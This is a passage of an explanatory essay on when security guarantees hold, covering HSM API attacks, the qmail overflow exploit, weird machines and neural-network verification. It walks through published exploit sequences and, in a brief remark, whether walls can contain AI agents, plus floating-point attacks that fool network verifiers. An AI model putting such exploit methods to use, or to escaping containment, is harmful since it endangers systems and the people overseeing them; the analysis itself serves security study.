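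A data diode restricts which way data flows but not its content. It will carry any file, and a program on the receiving side has to open it.

### Making a takeover harmless

In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) suggests confining a program that opens a file. His example is jpegtopnm, which converts a JPEG picture into a plain bitmap. The operating system lets it read the picture, write the bitmap and use a limited amount of memory, and blocks everything else.

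Suppose an attacker sends a picture that exploits a bug and takes complete control of jpegtopnm. The attacker can now make it produce any bitmap. But they could have done that anyway by sending an ordinary picture, so they have gained nothing from the bug.

In 2003 Mark Dowd found a flaw in the code that the mail program Sendmail used to extract an address from a message. An attacker could take over the whole server by sending one email. If that code had been confined so that it could output only an address, the attacker could only have chosen which address it extracted. The engineers of DARPA's quadcopter used a similar defence by letting the camera software send out only the positions of boxes.

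The method assumes that whoever sends the picture is allowed to control the entire output, which isn't true of a program that combines data from several people. In a list of email subjects, for example, one sender should not be able to change another's line. Bernstein proposes processing each message separately and combining the results as late as possible. He also assumed that the processor doesn't leak secrets from one program to another, and called this debatable about ten years before Spectre. Confinement also can't help if the picture's content is harmful, as in a forged invoice.

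### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant computer that holds cryptographic keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Banks adopted these modules to protect customers' PINs from their own staff. In a system that IBM introduced in 1977, the bank calculates a PIN by encrypting the customer's account number with a secret PIN key. Anyone who learns that key can calculate every customer's PIN.

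The best modules are very hard to open. The IBM 4758 has a mesh of sensors around its electronics and erases its keys if it detects tampering. Anderson notes in *Security Engineering* that the 4758 was the first commercial product evaluated to the highest level of tamper resistance then set by the US government.

But the bank's computers still have to send the module commands. These commands must allow legitimate work, such as checking a PIN a customer has typed, without letting a dishonest employee discover the PIN for every account (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, *Cryptographic processors*, 2005).

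In *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems*, Bond and Anderson (2001) showed that the Visa Security Module, a widely used design from the 1980s, failed to enforce Visa's policy that no single employee of any bank in its network should learn a customer's PIN.

The module has little secure memory, so it keeps only a few master keys inside. The bank's computer stores the other keys, encrypted under a master key. {X}K means X encrypted under K, and M is one of the master keys. A programmer at the bank can copy {PIN key}M but can't decrypt it.

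### Two attacks that use only permitted commands

Each cash machine needs its own terminal key. The module creates two random shares, T₁ and T₂, and separate people carry them to the machine so that no one courier learns the key. The terminal key is T₁ ⊕ T₂. The module also gives the bank's computer the encrypted shares, {T₁}M and {T₂}M, and has a command that combines two encrypted shares into an encrypted terminal key.

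A dishonest programmer submits the same share twice. Since

T₁ ⊕ T₁ = 0

the module returns {0}M, which is a valid terminal key made up entirely of zeros. Another command encrypts the PIN key under any terminal key, so that cash machines can check PINs when the network is down. The programmer uses it with the all-zero key, takes the result home and decrypts it.

Bond and Anderson found this attack by reading the list of commands. They found a second one with a program that traced how commands could turn one kind of key or data into another. It exploits the fact that the module treats PIN keys and terminal keys as the same type. The module also has communications keys, which protect messages to cash machines and have their own master key, C. The attack takes two commands:

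1. The programmer enters a customer's account number as if it were a new communications key. The module returns {account number}C.
2. The programmer asks the module to re-encrypt this "communications key" under a terminal key, but supplies {PIN key}M instead of a terminal key. The module returns {account number}PIN key.

That is the customer's PIN. Each command has a sensible purpose, and the module carried out both correctly.

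These attacks succeed inside the stated threat model, because the bank's own programmer was the attacker the module was meant to stop. The designers had protected the keys well and given each command a legitimate use, but apparently nobody had analysed what the commands could do together. Researchers at the time knew how to verify protocols of three to five messages. The standard software for the IBM 4758 had about 150 commands, so there were more than three million possible sequences of three commands, without counting the different data each command could take.

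Repeating a single command can also be dangerous. Many modules used the old DES cipher, and finding one of its keys takes about 2^55 attempts on average. But an attacker can ask the module to create 2^16 keys and encrypt the same test message under each. A guess now succeeds if it matches any of them, so finding one takes only about

2^55 / 2^16 = 2^39

attempts, a few days' work for a home computer in 2001. Often one key of a type is enough to expose the others. Bond and Anderson used a variation of this method to extract the master key from a real module made by a company called Prism.

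IBM tried to prevent confusion between types by combining each key's type with the key that encrypts it. Suppose a bank sends another bank a key of type A, encrypted under a transport key T combined with the type, T ⊕ A. Someone who holds a share of T can alter that share so that the receiving module stores T ⊕ A ⊕ B instead. If they then present the incoming key as type B, the module calculates

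(T ⊕ A ⊕ B) ⊕ B = T ⊕ A

The key decrypts correctly, but the module now treats it as type B and allows everything that type permits. The person making the change doesn't need to know T.

Later modules have also had more ordinary flaws. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) describes 14 vulnerabilities that the company's researchers found in one model and helped its manufacturer fix. According to Schneier on Security's *Hacking Hardware Security Modules* (2019), some of the attacks let a person without a password take full control of the module and retrieve all its secrets remotely. The researchers could also install a backdoor that survived a software update.

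### qmail

Bernstein began writing the mail server qmail in 1995 because he was tired of security holes in Sendmail, which had fourteen in 1996 and 1997 alone. A mail server has to accept input from strangers, so he tried to limit what each part of the program did with it.

Bernstein's *The qmail security guarantee* lists seven design rules. Several limit what an attacker could gain from a bug. He divided qmail into programs that did not trust each other, and only two of them ran as root, the account with full control of the machine. Another rule was to avoid parsing, or working out the structure of free-form text. Programs that parse text often differ on where one item ends and the next begins. The bug in the verified server Verdi, where a line break inside a name became a second request, was an error of this kind. The last two rules were to keep the program simple and to "write bug-free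 code".

In March 1997 Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. The offer excluded flaws in the operating system and attacks that only make the service unavailable. Ten years later, he raised it to $1,000. By then more than a million mail servers ran qmail, and he knew of only four bugs in its 1.0 releases, none of them security holes. He no longer thought that splitting qmail into separate programs had helped, because a bug in almost any of them could still expose someone's mail. He thought qmail had avoided security holes by having very few bugs.

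### An assumption that expired

In May 2005 Georgi Guninski reported three flaws in qmail. One of them was in the code that enlarges a block of memory when a line of text outgrows it. If the line needs n bytes, qmail reserves roughly

n + n/8

bytes. It stores this number in 32 bits, so the count starts again from zero at 2^32, or about 4 GB. If n is just below 2^32, the sum is about 2^32 + 2^29, and qmail records only 2^29. It then copies nearly 4 GB of text into a space of 512 MB and overwrites whatever comes next. The faulty code belonged to a set of text-handling routines that Bernstein had recommended because they made such overruns easy to avoid.

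Bernstein rejected the report, saying that "nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each qmail-smtpd process", the program that receives mail from the internet. This was a safe assumption when he wrote qmail, because most servers had far less than 4 GB of memory and 32-bit processors could not give one program more than that. INCIBE's *CVE-2005-1515*, an entry for another of the three flaws, describes that flaw as affecting only 64-bit machines with a large amount of virtual memory, which were still fairly unusual in 2005.

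Fifteen years later, the security company Qualys built a working attack. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) confirms that every qmail package the company examined limited the memory of qmail-smtpd, to about 7 MB on Debian 10. But none limited the memory of qmail-local, the program that delivers mail to users' mailboxes. qmail-local contained the same faulty code, and anyone could reach that code by sending an email.

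The attack needs 8 GB of memory and 4 GB of disk space on the server, and works roughly like this:

1. The attacker sends an email with a header line of nearly 4 GB. The overrun changes the records that the system keeps about which memory is in use.
2. Because of the false records, qmail-local gives up some memory that contains part of the C library, a standard collection of functions.
3. The next header line fills the gap. It replaces the address of the function that opens files with the address of one that runs commands.
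4. When qmail-local tries to open a file named after part of the recipient's address, it runs that text as a command.

The attacker can run commands as any user except root and a few system accounts. The separation that Bernstein had come to think useless prevents a complete takeover, but the attacker can still read and change almost everyone's mail.

Bernstein replied that the assumption had been on his website for many years, and that he limited the memory of every qmail program and recommended that others do the same. Qualys reported that he did not pay the reward because he considered the flaw to be in the operating system's startup scripts.

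Solar Designer (2020), in *Short notes on qmail security guarantee*, searched qmail's files and found no instruction to limit memory. The only mention was in Bernstein's response to Guninski, apparently added after the 2005 report, and it covered only qmail-smtpd. Elsewhere, the qmail site advertised that header lines could be as long as memory allowed. Zalewski (2020), under the same title, argued that developers who rely on an unusual limit should make the program check that it is in place. Qualys wrote a patch that added a limit to qmail itself.

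The 1997 offer did not include a memory limit, and defenders who add a condition after a report have changed their threat model. The 2020 attack is therefore best counted as a break within the original model. Still, one serious hole in 23 years is a very good record for a program that handles strangers' email, although $500 was not much of an incentive to look for others. Rechecking the assumption every few years would have taken little effort, since it depended on how much memory servers had, which was clearly growing.

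### Weird machines

Dullien points out in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* that experts often misjudge whether a bug is exploitable. His theory explains why exploitability is hard to judge. A programmer has an intended machine in mind, with a set of states and rules for moving between them, but the real computer can be in vastly more states. Dullien calls a state "weird" if it matches nothing in the intended machine and is not a normal step between two intended states.

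A program that enters a weird state usually keeps running. Its ordinary operations now act on data they were not meant to handle, and the attacker's inputs determine which operations run. The inputs therefore work like instructions for a new computer, which Dullien calls a weird machine. An exploit is a program that runs on this machine and violates a security property. In the qmail attack, the instructions were header lines of carefully chosen lengths.

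To find out whether a program could resist this, Dullien designed a very small one. It stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. Users always send a password and a secret. If the password is new, the program stores the pair. If the password is already stored, the program prints the secret stored with it and deletes that pair.

A defender stores a random secret under a random password, and the attacker tries to make the program print the secret. If the program works as intended, the attacker can only guess, and each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^32. Dullien lets the attacker pause the program once and flip any single bit in memory, except in the few cells that stand for the processor's registers. This attacker is powerful but plausible, since in 2015 Mark Seaborn and Dullien had used Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory, to take over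 an operating-system kernel.

### The version with a linked list

The first version keeps its pairs in a linked list. Each record has three cells: a password, a secret and the address of the next record. By storing and retrieving some pairs of their own, the attacker can arrange the memory like this:

| Cells | Record | Password | Secret | Next address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | Attacker's pair A | a | s | 6 |
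| 6 to 8 | Attacker's pair B | b | t | n |
| 9 to 11 | Defender's pair | d | x | m |

The next free space starts at cell 12, and the attacker wants x. The attack takes three steps:

1. The attacker flips the last bit of cell 5, which changes the address from 6 to 7 (110 to 111 in binary). The program now reads a record that starts one cell too late. It treats t as a password, n as a secret and d as the next address.
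2. The attacker sends t as a password, which they know because they chose it. The program prints n and deletes the false record. To delete a record, it writes the address of the next free space in the record's third cell. That cell contains the defender's password, so 12 replaces d.
3. The attacker sends 12 as a password. The program finds it in cell 9 and prints x.

The program never ran an instruction out of order, so a defence that only checks for that would not have noticed anything.

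### The version with a flat array

The other version stores the pairs in 5,000 fixed slots and searches them in order. It can be slower, but it keeps no addresses in the memory the attacker can change. If a bit flips in a stored password or secret, the program still reads the result as a password or secret.

Dullien lists five things a flip can do and shows that an attacker without the flip could get the same results:

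| Effect of the flip | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|
| Changes a password | Retrieve the secret and store it under the new password. If the old password is unknown, so is the new one |
| Changes a secret | Retrieve the secret and store a changed one |
| Turns a password into zero, which marks the slot as empty | Retrieve the secret, which also empties the slot |
| Makes two passwords identical | Use a different password for one pair and request the pairs in the same order |
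| Turns a secret into zero | Send an invalid request, which also makes the program print zero |

To imitate the flip, an attacker without it may need to fill up to 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and empty them again, which takes up to about 10,000 extra messages. The flip therefore helps an attacker no more than 10,000 extra guesses would, and that many guesses have about a one in 430,000 chance of finding the password.

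Both versions take the same inputs and do the same job, so counting inputs would not have shown which one was safe. The proof for the flat array covers only one flip, and Dullien states without proof that the list of five effects is complete.

The list appears to leave out flips in empty slots. When the program deletes a pair, it sets the password to zero but leaves the secret in memory. An attacker who flips one bit of that zero knows the new password, such as 1 or 2, and can use it to retrieve the old secret. The attacker gains nothing from this in Dullien's game, because they see everything the program prints and have already seen that secret. In a real service that sends each answer only to the person who asked, the attacker could read a secret after its owner had collected it. A programmer could prevent this by setting the secret to zero as well.

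## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. Its verdicts count only attacks inside each threat model.

| Case | Guarantee | Attacker's access | Grounds for confidence | Attacks outside the model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | Ciphertext reveals nothing about the message | Ciphertext, unlimited computing power | Proof | Duplicate pad pages (Venona) | Held |
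| AES, one random key | Nobody can feasibly tell it from a random permutation | Messages of the attacker's choice | Failed attacks, partial proof | Cache timing | Held |
| SIKE | Public keys don't reveal the shared secret | Public keys | Failed attacks | Hertzbleed | Broken in 2022 |
| OCB2 | The receiver rejects forged messages | Messages of the attacker's choice | Proof with an error | None needed | Broken in 2018 |
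| WPA2 handshake | The key stays secret | Control of the radio link | Proof | Key reinstallation (KRACK) | Held, but attackers could read traffic |
| seL4 | Programs can't cross forbidden boundaries in memory | Any program on the machine | Proof | Spectre, cache-operation flaw | Held |
| DARPA's rebuilt aircraft | Remote attackers can't take control | Radio, source code, one partition on board | Proofs of some parts, failed attacks | Jamming, hardware tampering (both excluded) | Held in three assessments |
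| CompCert's verified stages | The output behaves like the source program | Random test programs | Proof, failed tests | Errors in the front end and processor specification | Held |
| Data diode | Nothing flows back | Any software on either network | Physics | USB sticks | Sound if no return path exists |
| Visa Security Module | No single employee learns a PIN | The module's own commands | Tamper-resistant hardware | None needed | Broken by 2001 |
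| qmail | No security holes | Any email | Few known bugs | Operating-system flaws (excluded) | Broken in 2020 |

### Eight candidate properties

Comparing the cases suggests eight properties that might explain why some systems held and others fell. A property isn't necessary if a system held without it, and it isn't sufficient if a system fell despite having it. A dozen cases that weren't chosen at random can't show much more than that.

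Without an **exact guarantee**, nobody can determine whether a system has held, so this property is necessary almost by definition. Cryptographers could place the 2009 related-key attacks outside the AES security game because its rules give the attacker only one key. Bernstein's offer of a reward for a security hole in qmail didn't specify how much memory the server had, so in 2020 he and Qualys could both claim to be right. An exact guarantee doesn't protect a system by itself, since OCB2 had one and attackers needed only a single encryption to defeat it.

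A threat model that lists attack methods can have gaps. The designers of DES, for example, prepared for differential cryptanalysis but apparently not for linear cryptanalysis. The threat models of the one-time pad and SIKE instead limit what an attacker can access. SIKE was still broken, because nobody had an argument covering everything an attacker could compute from its public keys.

The systems that held are either small or rely on a small part for their guarantee. The quadcopter carried a whole copy of Linux, but could still fly safely after attackers had taken Linux over. The IBM 4758 had about 150 commands, too many to analyze fully with the methods of the time. Small size makes a full analysis possible but doesn't make it correct. OCB2 fits into a few lines of algebra, and its error still went unnoticed for fourteen years.

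**Inputs that analysis can cover completely.** Analysis can cover all of a system's inputs even when there are a huge number of them. The seL4 proof covers every program anyone could run on the kernel. Testing can't replace such an argument, as Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Suppose a program accepts a kilobyte of data, which allows about 10^2400 different inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A random input has a 1 in 10^2300 chance of doing so, and someone testing a billion inputs a second would never find one that does. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one directly. The qmail attack used such an input, because the faulty sum went wrong only for lines of nearly 4 GB.

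**No reliance on human judgement.** When a program tries to use an empty capability slot, seL4 returns an error, and the program can't change that with clever wording or a false identity. Confining a picture converter can't stop a forged invoice from deceiving someone, because that depends on the person looking at it. Excluding human judgement seems necessary while a mechanism is running, but people still have to decide what the system should guarantee, and IronFleet's developers and outside reviewers disagreed about that.

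The cases differ in whether people could check the assumptions and whether the assumptions stayed true. An inspector can look for a return path in a data diode, but no Soviet clerk could have discovered the duplicate pad pages by examining one book. An assumption can also stop being true, as qmail's assumption about memory did.

Removing an assumption is better still. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer protects a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk, which assumes that an attacker can't find the key. If the computer instead stores only a one-way hash of each password, it can check a login without being able to recover the password. The file then no longer has to stay secret, though an attacker can still guess weak passwords.

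Assumptions about what attackers don't yet know are hard to check and can become false without warning. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on Bernstein's blog, quotes a June 2026 defence of Kyber on the grounds that no known attack used the extra structure of its lattices to beat general methods at the key sizes in use. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that, in theory, solves some of the problems behind Kyber and Dilithium faster than earlier methods.

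The gain appears only with keys much larger than anyone uses, according to Anthropic's statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes in full. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need at least 2^1000 quantum bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The June argument therefore remains literally true, but it is now less reassuring. Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised it in unstructured ones.

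A group of cryptographers who reviewed the result recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems that let users replace a scheme quickly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

In July 2026, Anthropic also reported a large advance against LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, although the company had not finished analysing it. It would break a 13-round version of LEA, but the full cipher has eleven more rounds, which give it a margin against unknown attacks. SIKE had no comparable margin, and an attack based on one theorem broke it.

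The one-time pad has no security margin and doesn't need one. A margin seems necessary only where a proof doesn't cover every attack. AES has only a partial proof, but it does have a margin. One missing check was enough to crash the seL4 kernel, so seL4 has little margin despite its proof.

**Breaks that are recognisable and rewarded.** HAWK's team withdrew the scheme after the attack on it, according to the security company Keyfactor. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Matthew Green contrasts that attack, which anyone can check by running the code, with the attack on seven-round AES. The Venona codebreakers, however, kept their breaks secret.

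Rewards make a record of failed attacks more informative, though they don't make the system stronger. Knowing how much work went into the attacks would also help. Green has started a project, announced in *New website*, to estimate how many hours people have spent attacking the problems behind public-key encryption.

| Property | AES | seL4 | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact guarantee | Yes | Yes | Necessary |
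| Limits on access | Yes | Yes | Necessary |
| Small, fixed mechanism | Yes | Small, but still changing | Helps |
| Inputs covered by analysis | Only for some attacks | Yes, within the hardware model | Necessary without a margin |
| No human judgement while running | Yes | Yes, once configured | Necessary |
| Checkable, lasting assumptions | Mostly, if the software avoids timing leaks | Partly, since one was false until 2026 | Necessary for users |
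| Margin for unknown attacks | Three of ten rounds | Little | Necessary without a full proof |
| Recognisable, rewarded breaks | Yes | Recognisable, but fewer people look | Helps people judge the record |

### Bypassed, not penetrated

People who accept these verdicts still disagree about what follows from them. One side thinks the cases refute the claim that attackers always surprise defenders:

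1. If the claim were true, attackers should have defeated all these guarantees by now.
2. The defenders stated their guarantees in advance, and skilled people have tried for years to defeat them.
3. No attack inside the model has succeeded against the one-time pad, AES or seL4.
4. So attackers don't always surprise defenders.

The other side thinks the surprise has only moved elsewhere:

1. People who use AES or seL4 want to keep their secrets, and a guarantee about one component is only a means to that.
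2. Attackers take the cheapest route, which usually goes around the strongest component.
3. The routes they took were ones the defenders had not prepared for.
4. So attackers still surprise defenders.

Supporters of the second argument often cite Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004) reproduces slides with his three laws of security, including that absolutely secure systems do not exist and that "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated". Kabay (2004) reports in *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography* that Shamir said he knew of no major security failure in which hackers had used heavy-duty cryptanalysis.

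There is good evidence that attackers go around ciphers, but it also suggests that the ciphers are strong, since attackers do this because direct attacks seldom work. Direct attacks were once more successful, and Shamir's *How Cryptosystems Are Really Broken* credits mathematical codebreaking with a major effect on the outcome of the Second World War. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) describes direct breaks of established cryptography as exceedingly rary, and the last cipher it lists as catastrophically broken dates from 1987. Shamir predicted in the same lecture that AES would stay secure for the foreseeable future. His law that cryptography is typically bypassed does have exceptions, such as the Flame malware, which relied on a real break of MD5.

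The second argument's weakest premise is that defenders had not prepared for the bypasses. Researchers had warned about cache leaks in AES software years before anyone exploited them, and about the cache operations in seL4 years before anyone reported a flaw there. They knew which parts were risky but not what the attack would look like. KRACK fits the argument better, because nobody had noticed the gap between the two Wi-Fi proofs. Spectre falls in between, because researchers knew about the danger but not its scale.

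Some of the disagreement comes from confusing a component with the system around it. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, counts Spectre as a violation of the information-flow property proved for seL4, although the survey itself describes that property as covering only storage channels. Calling Spectre a violation fairly describes what users experienced, but the attack falls outside what the theorem covers.

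A simple calculation shows how little a strong component may do for the whole. Suppose a system is secure only if its cipher and ten other parts all hold, each of the ten holds with probability 95%, and failures are independent. With a cipher that holds with probability 99%, the whole system holds with probability

0.99 × 0.95^10 ≈ 59.3%

A perfect cipher raises the chance of avoiding data loss to only 59.9%, so the customer still has about a 40% chance of losing data even if the engineer was right about the cipher.

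How much it takes to improve security also differs between large systems and ciphers. Another of Shamir's laws is that halving your vulnerability means doubling your spending. This roughly fits a large system, where each bug is harder to find than the one before. Threatpost's *‘Fully Secure Systems Don’t Exist’* quotes him as saying that finding the last bug would take "totally unreasonable money". The law is far too pessimistic for a cipher. AES-256 uses fourteen rounds instead of AES-128's ten, so it takes about 40% more work to run, but trying every key takes 2^128 times as long.

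The first argument therefore refutes the usual form of the claim, because "always" is false. It doesn't show that complete systems are safe, and the second argument is the more useful warning for anyone deciding whether to trust one. But a bypass through a published assumption is much less surprising than a break whose location nobody could have predicted, because defenders can watch that assumption and sometimes remove it.

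### What observation can refute

Sceptics can always reply that AES will be broken one day. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that such a prediction can be confirmed but never refuted, because it has no deadline. For example, Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the claim that someone will eventually guess it.

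He states the problem in terms of sets. Let Y be the set of things that will never suffer a bad outcome. We can observe that something is not in Y, because it fails, but never that it is. Now compare two claims about a measure, where X is the set of systems that use it:

- The measure is sufficient, so everything in X is also in Y. A single system in X that fails refutes this.
- The measure is necessary, so everything in Y is also in X. To refute this, someone would have to find a system that is in Y but not in X, and nobody can observe that a system is in Y.

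The designers of AES claimed that the cipher, used with a random key, would resist every feasible attack. Anyone could have proved them wrong by finding such an attack, whereas the view that attackers always get in eventually can't be disproved this way. Because the designers' claim could have been refuted, its survival through 28 years of public attacks counts in their favour.

Herley's argument also applies to the eight properties. If "necessary" means that a system without the property will fail someday, no observation could prove the list wrong. A claim with a time limit can be tested. For example, AES refutes the claim that a cipher needs a complete proof to survive 25 years of public attack. The table's verdicts are best read as claims with a time limit, except for the exact guarantee, because "held" can't be defined without it.

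Proofs have this problem too, because they start from assumptions about attackers. A successful attack reveals that an assumption underestimated what attackers can do, but nothing reveals that an assumption overestimated it, so security measures tend to accumulate. In AES the waste is probably small, since a few unnecessary rounds would slow it only a little. The waste can be larger in seL4, because owners who want the confidentiality theorem to apply have to do without interrupts.

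*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories did and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems did. Claims about Wi-Fi's security developed this way when researchers responded to KRACK with a model that included key installation. But defenders may also use a revision to deny that anything went wrong, as with qmail's memory limit. A revised claim is respectable only if the old one stays on record as broken, or as too narrow to protect its users.

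### Narrow and rich domains

Yudkowsky's distinction between rich and narrow domains predicts which systems can resist an attacker cleverer than their designers. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich for us if its possibilities are too many and too irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and its known rules don't let us easily prove that some outcome is impossible. In a narrow domain, we can examine every option. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the example of tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. The nine squares can be filled in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, and symmetry makes most of them redundant.

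A real game of tic-tac-toe or chess allows more than its rules describe. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other ways to win at chess, including bribing the referee, drugging the opponent and moving pieces while nobody is looking. Attackers can likewise exploit features of a security system that its rules leave out, even when the system is as simple as a ten-button keypad. Cloudflare shows a keypad on which the 1, 5, 8 and 0 keys are worn. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, but only 4! = 24 remain if it uses each worn key once.

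The distinction works well for the one-time pad and seL4. Both allow far too many attacks to list, but they count as narrow because a proof limits what any attack can achieve. Within that limit the attacker's intelligence makes no difference, which is why Yudkowsky says of a system with no ways to misbehave that "it's not an arm-wrestling contest". Venona and Spectre exploited the richer world outside the proofs, where a printing centre can reuse pages and a processor can run instructions early. A data diode can be narrow because it does so little, but AI agents need broad access to information to be useful, which is one reason Green doubts in *New website* that walls alone can contain them.

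AES fits less neatly because nobody can search all the ways to attack it, and its theorem rules out only one kind of attack. By Yudkowsky's definition, then, even the mathematical game is rich. A new mathematical idea could in principle break AES, as Kani's theorem broke SIKE, yet AES has held for as long as anyone has attacked it. Narrowness is apparently the surest way to resist a cleverer attacker, but a large enough security margin has also worked so far.

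The Visa Security Module is a difficult case for the opposite reason. Its list of commands looked narrow, but its designers missed a two-command theft that Bond and Anderson found with a search program. Yudkowsky defines a rich domain relative to the intelligence of whoever examines it, and here the attackers had the better tool. The designers could have run the same kind of search before they sold the module.

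## AI models measured against these properties

Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn one list of numbers into another through many rounds of multiplication and addition, with a simple nonlinear step between rounds. Developers set the multipliers by training the network on examples instead of writing them by hand, so the multipliers don't come from a programmer working to a specification. Researchers can still write a specification afterwards and try to prove that the network meets it.

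### The ACAS Xu networks

The closest match to the systems that held is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, which tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Engineers had stored this advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which they feared was too large for certified aircraft hardware. The networks trained to replace the table need less than 3 MB. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out in *Reluplex* to prove that an early prototype of these networks gives sensible advice.

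Each network's five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the drone follows the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so untested values always remain between any two tested ones.

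Each network has 300 internal nodes. A node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a function called a ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

This function is a straight line on either side of zero. If we knew which side every node was on, the network would reduce to linear equations, which standard software solves quickly. But with 300 nodes, there are up to 2^300 combinations.

A tiny network shows how a proof can get by with fewer. Suppose its output is

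y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and we want to prove that y is never more than 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, which proves only that y is at most 2. So we split the problem. If x is positive or zero, the second term is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Two cases cover infinitely many inputs.

The Reluplex solver splits ReLU nodes into two cases as rarely as it can. It temporarily allows a node's input and output values to be inconsistent, repairs them, and splits the node only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

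Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, four of them on many networks and six on a single network each, for 171 checks in total. The solver proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. One counterexample was an input on which a network's output differed from the original table, and the engineers planned to retrain that network. The other 35 violated a rule that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The team decided this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. That may well be right, but it means the rule the experts had written didn't match what they wanted.

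The properties also cover only the network's advice. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that a drone following that advice stays clear of other aircraft. The proofs are about the network's five input numbers, so they can't protect a drone whose sensors supply the wrong ones.

### Rounding errors

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1000 + 1 rounds to 1000, so

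(1000 + 1) − 1000 = 0, but (1000 − 1000) + 1 = 1

Rounding in either the solver or the network can invalidate a proof about the network. The solver Reluplex used floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It regularly measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected it if it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a sound result.

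Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to efficiently find inputs that violated a verifier's robustness claim about a trained network. They also built networks designed to make another kind of verifier give wrong answers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers check the wrong target because their proofs describe an ideal network with unlimited precision, which nobody runs.

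These attacks exploit a false assumption about arithmetic, much as the cache flaw in seL4 resulted from a false assumption about hardware. The seL4 team had published its assumption, but Jia and Rinard complain that many verifiers model rounding inaccurately without properly discussing the consequences.

The problem persists in the field's annual competition. In earlier years the judges allowed small numerical errors, so one tool could "prove" a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe stricter rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A counterexample now fully counts only if it works exactly when run on one fixed version of the software, though they concede that borderline cases could still give different results on another machine.

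### How large a network can be

Size is usually measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. In 2017, Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 of these networks. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions in the competition within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

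The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool proved all 18 properties set for it. That test dates from 2022, so the maximum network size has not grown recently, although interest has. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams in 2025, and thirteen tools took part in 2026.

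Each proof behind the figure of 138 million covers only small changes to one picture, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. The network's design matters too, and language models are transformers, a type that is harder to analyse. One test in the competition used two transformers that classify images, with at most 76,000 parameters each. A language model with 70 billion parameters is more than 900,000 times as large. Another test included transformers among its image-generating networks, which had up to 68 million parameters but each take only five numbers as input.

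The results for the two small image classifiers are also hard to interpret. The overall winner proved 123 of 200 properties, but a lower-ranked tool called ACT reported proving all 200. The test's designers had removed most pictures with counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have scored extremely well. ACT's result may be genuine, but the judges marked ten of its answers on other tests as incorrect.

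### Randomised smoothing

For larger image classifiers, researchers can get a weaker guarantee without analysing the network's internals. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to a picture many times, classify each noisy copy and return the most common answer. A small change to the picture barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the most common answer if that answer is far enough ahead.

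Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer stays the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

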